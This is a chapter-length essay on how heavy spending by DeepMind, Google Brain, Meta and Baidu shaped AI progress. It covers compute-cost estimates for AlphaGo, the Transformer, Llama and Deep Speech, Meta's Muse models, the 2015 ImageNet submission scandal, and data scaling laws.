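DeepMind's best-known early result was AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. A typical position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can check every continuation. This is the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill had described in 1973. Silver, Huang, Maddison and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, reduced the search in four steps:

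1. A neural network learned to predict strong players' moves from 30 million recorded positions. It chose the same move as the human player 57% of the time.
2. The network played against earlier versions of itself and adjusted its choices towards moves that won.
3. A second network learned to estimate the likely winner from a position, using 30 million positions from games of self-play.
4. During a game, the program searched ahead only along moves that the first network considered promising. It judged the resulting positions with the second network and with quick simulated games.

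The paper has twenty authors, two of whom worked at Google rather than DeepMind. Training took about a month on 50 graphics processing units (GPUs), chips made for video games but also suited to neural networks. Those roughly 35,000 chip-hours would cost around $100,000 even at $3 an hour, the top of the range that Denain and Wu use. DeepMind's expenses for 2015 were more than 800 times as much, though that total also includes its other projects.

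AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Silver and colleagues measured how AlphaGo's strength changed with the hardware it used during play, allowing two seconds for each move. They used Elo ratings, in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

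| GPUs | Ordinary processors | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 2,181 |
| 2 | 48 | 2,738 |
| 4 | 48 | 2,850 |
| 8 | 48 | 2,890 |
| 64 | 428 | 2,937 |
| 112 | 764 | 3,079 |
| 176 | 1,202 | 3,140 |
| 280 | 1,920 | 3,168 |

The gains from more hardware fell steeply once the program had a few chips. The second GPU added 557 points, but going from 8 GPUs to 280 added only 278, or about 54 points per doubling. A 54-point lead is enough to win 58% of games against the version with half the hardware. Longer thinking times might have changed these results.

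Better methods made a bigger difference. On a single machine with eight GPUs, AlphaGo was rated nearly 1,000 points above Crazy Stone, one of the strongest earlier programs, which had a rating of 1,929. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser, Simonyan and colleagues, 2017) then described AlphaGo Zero, which learned only from games against itself. It reached a rating of 5,185 while playing on four of Google's own AI chips, whereas the version that beat Lee had a rating of 3,739 and used 48.

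AlphaGo Zero needed less hardware to play but much more to train. Its strongest version learned from 29 million games over 40 days. OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) estimated that training AlphaGo Zero took about 300,000 times as much computing as training AlexNet, the leading image-recognition system of 2012. A poorly funded group might have had the same idea but could hardly have tested it at that scale.

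AlphaGo is good evidence that money can speed up work on a well-chosen problem. "Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search" described its win over a professional as a feat previously thought to be at least a decade away. But Go is an unusually favourable problem, because its rules are exact, the winner is always clear, and a computer can produce as many practice games as its owner can afford. Progress on Go is weak evidence of how fast money would solve problems without these advantages.

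AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, is better evidence that DeepMind's methods could work outside games. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. Training was again a small part of the cost. DeepMind trained the version it published in 2021 on 128 cores of Google's AI chips for about eleven days.

### Google Brain's 2012 experiment

Google Brain began in 2011 as a part-time project of Jeff Dean and Greg Corrado of Google and Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor. They wanted to find out what neural networks could do with much more data and computing power than universities had used. *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato, Monga and colleagues, 2012) reported the project's first prominent result.

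The experiment tested whether a network could learn to recognise objects from pictures that nobody had labelled. The researchers trained a network with a billion adjustable connections on 10 million stills, each from a different YouTube video. The network had to compress each picture and then reconstruct it, which it could do better by finding patterns that recur across pictures. Training took three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores.

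The researchers then looked for individual units in the network that responded to particular objects. They tested the units on 37,000 pictures, of which about 13,000 showed faces. The best unit distinguished faces from other pictures with 81.7% accuracy, compared with the 64.8% that labelling every picture "not a face" would have scored. Other units responded to human bodies and, famously, to cats.

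They also trained the network further on labelled pictures. It then sorted pictures into about 22,000 categories with 15.8% accuracy, compared with 9.3% for the best earlier result.

The run used about 1.15 million core-hours. At an assumed price of 5 to 10 cents per core-hour, it would have cost roughly $60,000 to $115,000, which was trivial for Google but a lot for most university groups. A year later, *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (Coates, Huval, Wang and colleagues, 2013), which Ng co-wrote, showed that three machines with GPUs could train a network of similar size in a couple of days, so the experiment no longer required a cluster as large as Google's.

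Later in 2012 a different approach overtook the experiment. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered AlexNet in the main image-recognition competition. They had trained it on labelled pictures for five to six days, using two GPUs sold for video games. Its top five guesses missed the right answer for 15.3% of pictures, compared with 26.2% for the next-best entry. Most of the field soon adopted the Toronto group's approach. The group had relied on a large collection of labelled pictures and on cheap, powerful graphics cards, both of which other people had paid for.

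Google responded by buying the group. Hinton and his two students set up a company with no products and auctioned it. Huxiu (虎嗅网) reports that Google won with a $44 million bid, almost $15 million per person, and completed the purchase in 2013. DeepMind had reportedly offered $10 million, nearly half of its cash. The purchase itself added little to the world's research, because all three researchers were already working on the subject.

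### Google's chips and the Transformer

Google also began designing its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs). Jouppi, Young, Patil and colleagues (2017), in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, explain that a 2013 projection had alarmed the company. Google might have to double the computing capacity of its data centres if people used voice search for three minutes a day and it recognised their speech with neural networks.

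The first TPU went into use in 2015. It mainly multiplied large grids of numbers, which is most of the work in running a neural network. Jouppi and colleagues, who were mostly Google employees, found it 15 to 30 times as fast as a contemporary GPU or ordinary processor on Google's own tasks. It could only run models that were already trained, but a second version, which Google announced in 2017, could also train new ones.

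Google's use of its own chips makes it harder to compare its spending with that of other laboratories. A laboratory that rents GPUs pays for the hardware plus the profits of the chip maker and the cloud company. Google avoids much of that markup, although it has to pay to design its chips. Multiplying Google's chip-hours by market prices can therefore overstate what a training run cost the company.

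Google's most influential contribution was the Transformer, and the first versions cost very little to train. Eight researchers, mostly from Google Brain and Google Research, introduced it in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer, Parmar and colleagues, 2017). Earlier language systems usually processed a sentence one word at a time, so each step could not start until the one before it had finished. A Transformer compares every word with every other word to calculate how much each should influence the others. During training it can do this for a whole passage at once, which suits chips that perform many calculations in parallel.

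"Attention Is All You Need" reports that the larger version of its model, the transformer, beat the best earlier systems at translating English into German after training for three and a half days on eight GPUs. That is 672 chip-hours, or about $2,000 at $3 an hour. Nearly all of today's large language models, including those of Google's competitors, use some version of this design. Even allowing for salaries and earlier experiments, the cost of a training run is a poor measure of an idea's importance.

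Google gained only part of the benefit of the Transformer because it published the idea. OpenAI used it for its GPT models from 2018, and by 2023 all eight authors had left Google. When a company publishes research like this, its spending is more useful for forecasting the progress of the whole field than the company's own success.

Any figure for Google Brain's budget is a guess. In 2019 DeepMind spent about £0.7 million for each of its roughly 1,000 employees, including whatever computing Alphabet charged to it. If Google Brain had similar costs, a team of 500 would have needed about £350 million a year. Both numbers are uncertain, and Google Brain shared staff and machines with the rest of the company. But a large research group at Google probably cost hundreds of millions of pounds a year by the late 2010s.

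### The move from universities to companies

Hinton's group was part of a broader shift toward industry. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that the share of new AI PhDs taking jobs in industry rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020. Companies' share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. The share of papers at leading conferences with at least one author from industry grew more slowly, from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020.

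The difference between these measures fits the idea that computing costs drove much of the shift. Universities could still write papers, but few could afford to train the largest models. Stanford's 2025 AI Index counted a broader group, "notable" models, which Epoch AI selects for reasons such as technical advances or wide use. It found that companies produced nearly 90% of these in 2024, up from about 60% in 2023. The selection probably favours companies, since they have more resources to train and promote a model that many people will use.

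The shift weakens Karnofsky's argument somewhat. When a professor moves to Google, the company's research budget rises but the world has no more AI researchers. The professor may get more done with better computers and fewer grant applications, though students lose a teacher. A forecaster who adds up companies' budgets without subtracting what universities lost will overestimate the growth in research effort. The growth in computing is more clearly a real increase, since universities had no comparable machines to lose.

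### The merger and its aftermath

Google kept its two laboratories separate for nine years. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on the Transformer. Google rushed out a competitor, Bard, and a factual error in its launch material contributed to a fall of more than $100 billion in Alphabet's market value. In April 2023, Google combined DeepMind and Google Brain as Google DeepMind, with Hassabis in charge.

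虎嗅网 partly blames Hassabis for the delay, because he preferred reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind AlphaGo, and underestimated language models. This is at best a partial explanation, since DeepMind described the large language models Gopher in 2021 and Chinchilla in 2022, and other teams at Google had built the chatbot LaMDA before ChatGPT appeared. Google had the money, the chips and much of the research but was slower to turn them into a product, so its budget was a better guide to what its researchers could build than to what it would release to the public.

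The merger also makes DeepMind's accounts less useful. DeepMind reported that the merger had "no impact on the operations of the company", so its British accounts still cover only part of the combined laboratory. Wikipedia's *Google DeepMind* puts the whole laboratory at about 6,000 employees in 2025, six times as many as in 2020, but the increase includes people who already worked elsewhere at Google. DeepMind also changed the description of its specialism from "the research and application of cutting edge machine learning" in its accounts for 2022 to "AI systems development" a year later.

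Computing now costs far more than the old DeepMind ever spent. In February 2026 Alphabet planned to spend $175–185 billion on capital projects that year, and it has since raised the figure. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said most of the money would go to Google DeepMind and cloud computing, according to the Bulgarian newspaper Banker's *Google планира да удвои разходите си за технологии за изкуствен интелект* (2026). He did not say how much would pay for research.

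Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind in August 2026. He became the laboratory's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and he still runs Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of DeepMind. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who co-wrote the AlphaGo paper, took over the laboratory. 24tv.ua reports that Jeff Dean left Google at the same time to found a start-up with Sanjay Ghemawat, another of its best-known engineers, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently hired several of Google's leading AI specialists.

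Kavukcuoglu works in California and reports directly to Pichai. *Google*, an article on the Greek news site Insider.gr that relays Financial Times reporting, describes the change as a shift of control from London to Silicon Valley, and from scientific research towards products. His main task was to finish Gemini 4, Google's next major model. Google announced the first version, Gemini 4 Argon, at the end of September 2026 and initially restricted access to it (Business Today, *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*, 2026).

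## Facebook AI Research and its successors at Meta

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, built its laboratory from scratch. In December 2013 it hired Yann LeCun to run it, while he remained a part-time professor at New York University. At Bell Laboratories, LeCun had developed the convolutional network, the type of neural network that AlexNet later used. His announcement of the new laboratory described a "long-term goal of bringing about major advances in Artificial Intelligence" (quoted in Drobnis, 2013, *Facebook creating new Research Lab in Artificial Intelligence*).

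Facebook AI Research (FAIR) began with teams in New York, London and Menlo Park, California, where Facebook has its headquarters. According to The Conversation, Facebook spread the teams out so that leading researchers could join without much upheaval. LeCun's new office was a couple of blocks from his old one. A university loses less when a researcher keeps a post there, as LeCun did, than when one leaves entirely, so more of FAIR's hiring may have added to total research. Other teams at Facebook already used machine learning to place adverts, rank posts and suggest friends.

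FAIR published its papers and much of its code, which helped it recruit academics who wanted credit for their ideas. *Facebook's Pursuit of AI Smarts Leads It to Opening New Research Labs* (Vanian, 2018) reported that FAIR had about 170 people by July 2018 and was hiring more academics for a new laboratory in Pittsburgh. LeCun had handed over day-to-day management that January and become the company's chief AI scientist.

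Meta has never published FAIR's budget. It reports research and development spending only for the whole company, and the 2024 figure of $43.9 billion includes the engineers behind Instagram and virtual-reality headsets. The few sums it announced for FAIR covered only parts of the budget, such as an extra €10 million for the Paris laboratory in 2018. If each of FAIR's 170 people cost as much as a DeepMind employee did in 2017, the laboratory would have needed about £80 million a year. This is a guess, since the two laboratories may have paid their staff and charged for computing differently.

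### PyTorch and Llama

In 2017 FAIR released PyTorch, a free software library for building neural networks that has become its most widely used product. Training a network means working out how a small change to each of its connections would affect the error, then adjusting them all slightly. PyTorch records the calculations as a program runs and works out these effects automatically. Google's rival library, TensorFlow, originally required users to describe the whole network before running any of it, which made mistakes hard to trace. With PyTorch, researchers could write ordinary Python code and inspect each step.

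Convenience of this kind often slows software down, but Paszke and colleagues found in *PyTorch* (2019) that the library's speed was within 17% of the fastest alternative's on all six of their benchmarks. In 2020 OpenAI made PyTorch its standard tool and said the switch had cut the time it took to try out ideas in generative modelling from weeks to days. This is one company's impression of one kind of research, but it suggests that Facebook's spending sped up a competitor's work. Meta handed control of PyTorch to an independent foundation in 2022.

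Meta distributed a more expensive product with Llama, a family of language models. Touvron, Lavril, Izacard and colleagues introduced it in *LLaMA* (2023). They trained fairly small models on unusually large amounts of text, which costs more in training but makes the finished model cheaper to run. The version with 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns, also called weights) beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion, on most of their tests. The largest version took about a million chip-hours to train.

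Meta at first gave the weights of the original Llama model only to researchers who applied for them, but somebody posted them online within about a week. In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 under a licence that let most companies use it commercially. By then a separate product group, set up that year to work on generative AI, was in charge of the models. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, and its largest version took 30.8 million chip-hours to train. At the $1.50 to $3 an hour that Denain and Wu assume, that training would have cost $46 million to $93 million.

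### How open release spreads the benefit

Anyone who downloads a trained model can skip that cost and pay only to adapt it. Weeks after the first Llama appeared, a group at Stanford turned the smallest version into a chatbot called Alpaca for under $600. They had an OpenAI model write 52,000 examples of instructions and answers, then trained Llama on them for three hours. In a small blind comparison by the students who built it, Alpaca did about as well as the OpenAI model. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, later trained Llama models on the output of its own reasoning model, R1.

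Judging FAIR's funding by how Meta's chatbot ranked would understate what the money achieved. A laboratory could fall behind its rivals while its software and models sped up thousands of other projects, including the rivals' own.

The benefit of Meta's open releases is also easy to overstate. Most people who downloaded Llama would never have trained a comparable model themselves, so the saving is much less than the training cost multiplied by the number of users. Meta claimed a billion downloads by March 2025, but that number includes repeat downloads by the same users. The benefit also depends on what else was available. Researchers without PyTorch would have used TensorFlow or something similar, and by 2024 several other companies were releasing good models. PyTorch was probably more valuable than Llama, because researchers at nearly every leading laboratory came to rely on it for years,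 while a better model usually replaced each Llama within months.

### The break of 2025

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, in April 2025. The release was "widely panned as a dud", according to Fortune (2026). Meta had advertised Maverick's second place on LMArena, a site where people compare two anonymous chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. The version ranked second was an experimental one tuned for conversation. The version that people could download came 32nd when LMArena tested it.

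Some critics also accused Meta of training on the test questions. According to Fortune (2026), an executive who has since left the company called this "simply not true". LeCun told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the results had been "fudged a little bit", because the team had used different models for different tests. Both statements can be true, since a team can choose a favourable model for each test without training on the questions. LeCun added that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, lost confidence in everyone involved.

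In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its 28-year-old founder, Alexandr Wang. Scale paid most of the money to its existing shareholders, so little of it funded research, as with the purchase of DeepMind. Wang became head of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, which absorbed FAIR and the product group.

Zuckerberg then tried to recruit leading researchers one by one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, replied that only a few senior people could expect such sums and that they were not simply signing bonuses. The best-documented offer went to Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher. The New York Times reported that he turned down about $125 million over four years, then accepted about $250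 million. The accepted offer works out to about $62.5 million a year, roughly a hundred times DeepMind's average staff cost per employee in 2019.

Ten of the first eleven recruits Zuckerberg named came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. So, as at DeepMind, much of the extra money raised researchers' pay without increasing the number of researchers in the field.

In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from the division, including some at FAIR, leaving about 3,000. It spared the small group of highly paid recruits who were building the next models. Wang told staff that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to reach a decision.

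LeCun announced his departure in November. His new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. It works on "world models", which learn to predict how a physical situation will change, partly from video. LeCun thinks that language models cannot reach superintelligence however large they become. His investors were funding an approach that Meta no longer prioritized, so the decline of Meta's laboratory led to new research funding elsewhere.

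### The Muse models

Meta Superintelligence Labs released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) gives the model 52 points on the testing company's Intelligence Index, which combines results from several tests. Only the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored higher. Llama 4 Maverick had scored 18 and Scout 13. Part of the improvement came from a known technique, working through a problem at length before answering, which the Llama 4 models did not use.

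Muse Spark was also the first Meta model whose weights outsiders could not download. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported Zuckerberg's promise that open models would follow. In August, Meta released a small one, Muse Glimmer, which Artificial Analysis (2026) found weaker than comparable open models at office tasks. Meta followed it in October with Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters. According to Letem světem Applem's *Meta představila Muse Spark Open* (2026), it can run on two high-end Macs with a combined terabyte of memory. Meta's spending therefore still helps outsiders, but they no longer get its best model.

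Meta's position improved quickly until October. The table compares its best model with the leading model on the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis sometimes changes the tests in the index, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Date in 2026 | Meta's best model | Score | Leader | Leader's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | Muse Spark 1.2 | 54 | Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 7 |
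| 2 September | Muse Spark 1.3 | 62 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 4 |
| Mid-October | Muse Wonder Full | 56 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 2 |
| 27 October | Muse Wonder Full | at most 50 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | at least 8 |

The August scores come from OODA Loop's *Muse Spark 1.2*, the September scores from Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), and the mid-October scores from Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier*. For the last row, Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50, so Meta scored no higher than 50.

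The drop in late October came from a change of tests. In mid-October Muse Wonder Full was three points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and two weeks later it was at least seven behind. The new index draws 60% of its weight from tests with private questions or answers. Meta may have prepared its models too closely for the kinds of task in public tests, but the drop may also be due to the different subjects the new index covers. It is not possible to tell from the scores which explanation is right. Muse Wonder Full still ranked first on one of the nine tests, which involves long professional documents.

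The result fits poorly with Meta's own account. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) compares performance on tasks that the company had targeted in the later stages of training and tasks that it had not. Muse Wonder Full did better on the untargeted tasks than the trend for Muse Spark 1.3 would predict, which Meta attributes to a larger underlying model. However, Meta chose both sets of tasks. It also ranks its model first on its own "Personal Superintelligence Index", with 59.1 against 55.2 for Claude Opus 5.5.

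The leaders have since moved further ahead. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports a score of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. That month Meta released Muse Ember, a small, cheap model for repetitive work. Mint's *Meta takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Muse Ember AI model* (2026) reports that it scored 36, the same as Anthropic's small model. Zuckerberg said in October that larger models were on the way, according to Infobae's *Meta ve en Muse el impulsor de la superinteligencia personal* (2026).

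### Why heavy spending did not put Meta ahead

Meta spent about $39 billion on capital expenditure in 2024 and $72 billion in 2025, on the scale of the largest cloud companies, yet it did not have the best model in either year. Whether this is a counterexample to the idea that more money brings faster progress depends on how much of the money went into building models.

A large part of Meta's spending evidently did not go to language models, so the total was a poor guide to what it spent on them. Zuckerberg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that Meta had first ordered AI chips in bulk to recommend short videos, after falling behind TikTok, and had doubled the order in case it needed them for something else. He expected to have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of that year. The final training run of the largest Llama 3.1 model would have occupied all of them for less than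 four days. If that run accounted for only a tenth of Meta's research computing, as Denain and Wu estimate for OpenAI, all the research would have taken about five weeks of the full fleet. Many of the chips arrived during the year, so research's true share was higher, but that still leaves ample capacity for adverts and recommendations.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because Llama 4 disappointed even though Meta had more chips than most of its competitors. LeCun blames how Meta managed its researchers. He told the Financial Times that pressure from Zuckerberg to move faster made the product group choose safe, proven ideas and ignore newer ones from FAIR. Meta also points to organisation, but with a different remedy. It says that it rebuilt its methods "from first principles" after the overhaul of 2025, and Wang implied in his memo that the old teams were too large to decide quickly.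 Both accounts are self-interested, since LeCun was defending his laboratory and Meta was promoting its new one.

The choice of research direction explains less of Meta's slow start. LeCun doubted language models, but FAIR itself built the first Llama, and he had not managed the laboratory since 2018. Muse Spark's quick rise also suggests that the standard approach still had plenty to offer Meta. It doesn't refute LeCun's claim about superintelligence, which is about where that approach will stop working.

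The most convincing explanation for Llama 4's failure is the way Meta organised its AI work. The failure looked so surprising because Meta's advertising business had given it such a large budget. It is impossible to tell from the recovery how much the reorganisation mattered, because Meta changed its leaders, staff and spending at the same time. Much of the recovery also consisted of catching up with methods that competitors had already shown to work, and money probably buys this more reliably than it buys new ideas.

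Meta's rank matters less to Karnofsky's argument than it seems, because even if every laboratory doubled its budget and the whole field sped up, one of them would still come last. Meta's record is good evidence that total spending is a poor predictor of a company's position, but testing Karnofsky's claim would require measuring how fast the best models improved, whoever built them.

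## Baidu's Silicon Valley AI Lab and Vicarious

Baidu's Silicon Valley AI Lab and the start-up Vicarious, two of the six laboratories on Karnofsky's list, did not last. A forecaster who looked only at the survivors would overestimate what the new money achieved. Baidu's laboratory still matters because its researchers measured how much improvement a given increase in training data would bring.

Baidu runs China's leading search engine. In May 2014 it hired Andrew Ng, who had helped start Google Brain, as its chief scientist. According to Baidu (2014), he took charge of the new laboratory in Sunnyvale, California, and two others in Beijing. The announcement gave no budget. MIT Technology Review's *A Chinese Internet Giant Starts to Dream* (2014) reported that Baidu planned to invest $300 million over five years, but that sum was also meant to cover a development office on the same floor.

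Ng wanted 70 people in the laboratory by the end of 2015, and Time's *Chinese Search Giant Baidu Moves Into Google's Backyard* (2014) gave a planned staff of 200 for the whole centre. If everyone cost the same, the laboratory's share of the centre's spending would have been about $21 million a year, a quarter of what DeepMind spent in 2015. This estimate is based on plans, and Baidu may have spent more or less.

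Baidu already had commercial reasons to invest. Deep learning had cut the errors in its voice search by a quarter, and its chief executive, Robin Li, told investors that better-targeted adverts had raised profits. The company also wanted to recruit more widely. A former manager told MIT Technology Review that all of the 30 or so senior engineers and scientists at its earlier Silicon Valley laboratory were Chinese.

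Adam Coates, who ran the new laboratory, had led the Stanford work that matched Google Brain's 2012 network using a few GPU machines that cost about $20,000, a fiftieth of the price of Google's system. He and Ng hoped to build software that could learn without labelled examples, but their laboratory became known for collecting unusually large amounts of labelled speech.

### Deep Speech

Speech recognition systems at the time passed a recording through several stages, which specialists designed and tuned separately. Many relied on a dictionary that split each word into its basic sounds. *Deep Speech* (Hannun, Case et al., 2014) replaced most of these stages with one neural network. The network took in a spectrogram, which records how much energy a sound has at each pitch over time, and output the probability of each letter. A separate program trained on text then corrected misspellings such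 as "bostin" by searching for likely word sequences.

Baidu recorded 9,600 people reading aloud for a total of 5,000 hours. The researchers mixed in background noise from public videos, so each recording sounded different every time the network trained on it. They also played noise through some readers' headphones, because people change their voices when they talk over noise.

On a standard test of telephone conversations, Deep Speech got 25.9% of words wrong after training on 300 hours of calls, compared with 20.5% for a conventional system. With 2,300 hours, its error rate fell to 16.0%, the best published result, while the conventional system improved only to 19.9% with 2,000 hours. Some of Deep Speech's gain came from averaging four networks instead of using one. But the comparison suggests that a poorly funded field can reject a good method because nobody has tried it with enough data.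 If so, extra money can change which methods look promising, as well as speed up existing research.

*Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015) described a larger system a year later and had 34 authors, up from 11. The group trained one version on 11,940 hours of English and another on 9,400 hours of Mandarin, with few changes to the design. Training a model on a single GPU would have taken three to six weeks. The group cut this to between three and five days by spreading the work over 8 or 16 GPUs and writing its own software to use them efficiently. Each run therefore took at most 1,920 GPU-hours, which would cost less than $6,000 at $3 an hour. More importantly, researchers could test an idea in days instead of weeks.

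To compare the system with people, the group paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to transcribe the same recordings. Two workers transcribed each clip, and the group used the better transcript. The table shows the percentage of words that the system and the workers got wrong.

| Test | Deep Speech | Deep Speech 2 | Human workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles read aloud, 1992 set | 4.94 | 3.60 | 5.03 |
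| News articles read aloud, 1993 set | 6.94 | 4.98 | 8.08 |
| Audiobooks, clearer recordings | 7.89 | 5.33 | 5.83 |
| Audiobooks, harder recordings | 21.74 | 13.25 | 12.69 |
| American and Canadian accents | 15.01 | 7.55 | 4.85 |
| Indian accents | 45.35 | 22.44 | 22.15 |
| Real background noise | 67.94 | 21.79 | 11.84 |

Deep Speech 2 beat the workers on clear, read speech but made almost twice as many mistakes in real noise. The workers were not necessarily professional transcribers, so they were a modest standard. The Mandarin version made slightly fewer errors than five people working together (3.7% against 4.0%), but the test used only 100 short recordings.

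### The ImageNet violation

A separate team of five Baidu engineers worked on image recognition. Its supercomputer, Minwa, had 144 GPUs in 36 machines, according to *Deep Learning Algorithms with Applications to Video Analytics for A Smart City* (2015). In *Deep Image* (2015) the team called its approach "brute force". It accepted that more human effort might achieve the same results with less computing, but wrote that "human effort is precisely what we want to avoid".

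In May 2015 the team claimed a record on ImageNet, the test that had made AlexNet famous. The Register (2015) gives the team's error rate as 4.58%, compared with 4.8% for Google and 4.94% for Microsoft, a lead over Google of about one image in 450.

The organisers let each team submit results to their test server twice a week, or about 48 times between late November 2014 and mid-May 2015. ImageNet (2015) announced that Baidu's team had made at least 200 submissions, using at least 30 accounts. More than 40 of these submissions came in five days in March. A team that tests many slightly different versions can pick the one that happens to suit the test pictures best, even if it is no better at recognising new ones. Baidu's lead was so small that this could easily have decided the ranking.

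Ren Wu, who led the team, argued that the limit applied to each person and that the paper had five authors, in a defence quoted by the blogger dswalter in *A Look into Machine Learning's First Cheating Scandal*. This defence does not explain why five people needed 30 accounts. In a letter to staff reposted on a web forum, Baidu (2015) said an internal inquiry had found that Wu told junior engineers to exceed the limit. Baidu apologised in a note added to the paper, and the organisers banned the company for a year, according to Slashdot's *Baidu Forced To Withdraw Last Month's ImageNet Test Results* (2015).

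The episode is mainly a reason to be cautious about rankings, because companies with large budgets were competing over differences that repeated testing could produce. It matters little for judging the field's overall progress, since Google and Microsoft had both cut the error rate to about a third of AlexNet's independently of Baidu.

### How error falls with more data

The Silicon Valley laboratory's most lasting result began with a small experiment in the Deep Speech 2 paper, in which Amodei and colleagues trained the same network on different amounts of speech. It got 29.2% of words wrong after training on 120 hours of speech, 13.8% after 1,200 and 8.5% after 12,000. They summarised this as a fall of about 40% for every tenfold increase in data, although the first tenfold increase cut the error by 53%. The gains may have slowed because the network's size stayed fixed.

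Dario Amodei was listed first among the authors only because the list was alphabetical. Five months later, he was one of the three young researchers whose judgement Karnofsky relied on. From working on the paper, he had seen direct evidence that more data brought steady improvement, which is a better reason to expect progress than the size of Baidu's budget.

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, tested whether the same pattern appeared in other tasks. They studied translation from German to English, the prediction of the next word or letter in a text, image classification and speech recognition. For each task they went through these steps:

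1. They chose a leading type of network and a large set of training data.
2. They cut the data into random subsets, each about twice as large as the one before.
3. They trained networks of many sizes on each subset and kept the one that did best on separate test data.
4. They compared the lowest error at each step with the amount of data.

The experiments took about 50 years of GPU time, or 438,000 chip-hours, more than 200 times the computing for one training run of Deep Speech 2. At $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, that comes to $0.7 million to $1.3 million, which a university group would have struggled to pay.

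In every task, the error fell as a power of the amount of data:

error = α × m^β

Here m is the number of training examples, α is a constant that depends on the task and the network, and β is a negative number that sets how quickly the error falls as m grows. Multiplying the data by a fixed factor always cuts the error by the same percentage. Halving the error takes 2^(1/|β|) times as much data, and the last column of the table shows this factor.

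| Task | Measure of error | β | Cut in error from ten times the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | Wrong first guesses | −0.309 | 51% | 9 times |
| Speech recognition | Wrong letters | −0.299 | 50% | 10 times |
| Translation | Wrong words or word parts | −0.128 | 26% | 225 times |
| Predicting letters | Prediction loss | −0.094 | 19% | 1,600 times |
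| Predicting words | Prediction loss | −0.066 | 14% | 36,000 times |

Prediction loss falls as the model gives a higher probability to the word or letter that actually comes next. Halving it is not the same as halving the number of mistakes, so the language results are not directly comparable with the others.

Suppose a speech system trained on 12,000 hours of speech gets 8% of letters wrong. Reaching 4% would take about 120,000 hours, and reaching 2% about 1.2 million. The Mechanical Turk workers spent about 27 seconds on each five-second clip, or 5.4 hours of work for each hour of speech. At an assumed wage of $10 an hour, transcribing the extra speech would cost about $6 million to reach 4% and another $60 million to reach 2%.

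The computation needed for training rises even faster than the amount of data, because more data also calls for a larger network. In the image tests, the best network size grew with the amount of data to the power of 0.573. Halving the error would therefore take about 9.4 times the data and a network 3.6 times as large. Training computation is roughly proportional to the product of the two, so it would increase about 34-fold.

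Better designs did not change how quickly the error fell as data increased. Hestness and colleagues compared two quite different networks for predicting words and found almost the same β. An improved training method for predicting letters cut the error by about 5% at every amount of data, but did not make the curve steeper. Such a gain is worth more where extra data helps less. Cutting the error by 5% through data alone would take 2.2 times as much data in word prediction, but only 1.2 times as much in speech recognition. If the pattern holds, ideas remain valuable for language models even when a company can afford enormous amounts of data.

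The researchers also described where the law stops working. With very little data, a network can do no better than guess, which happened in the image tests with fewer than about 25 pictures of each kind of object. Some error will also remain however much data the network sees, for example because people have labelled some pictures wrongly. None of the real tasks had reached this limit, so the researchers could not tell where it lies.

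The largest networks often did worse than the law predicted. Some ran out of memory, and the longest training runs took six weeks. When the word-prediction networks began to miss the trend, the researchers adjusted the training settings until the results came close to it again. This was reasonable, since large networks are harder to train, but it makes the law harder to disprove, because researchers can always blame a bad result on the settings. They also had no theory that explained the values of β. Earlier theory had predicted −0.5 or −1, and at −0.5 halving the error would take only four times as much data.

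### Why a predictable curve matters to investors

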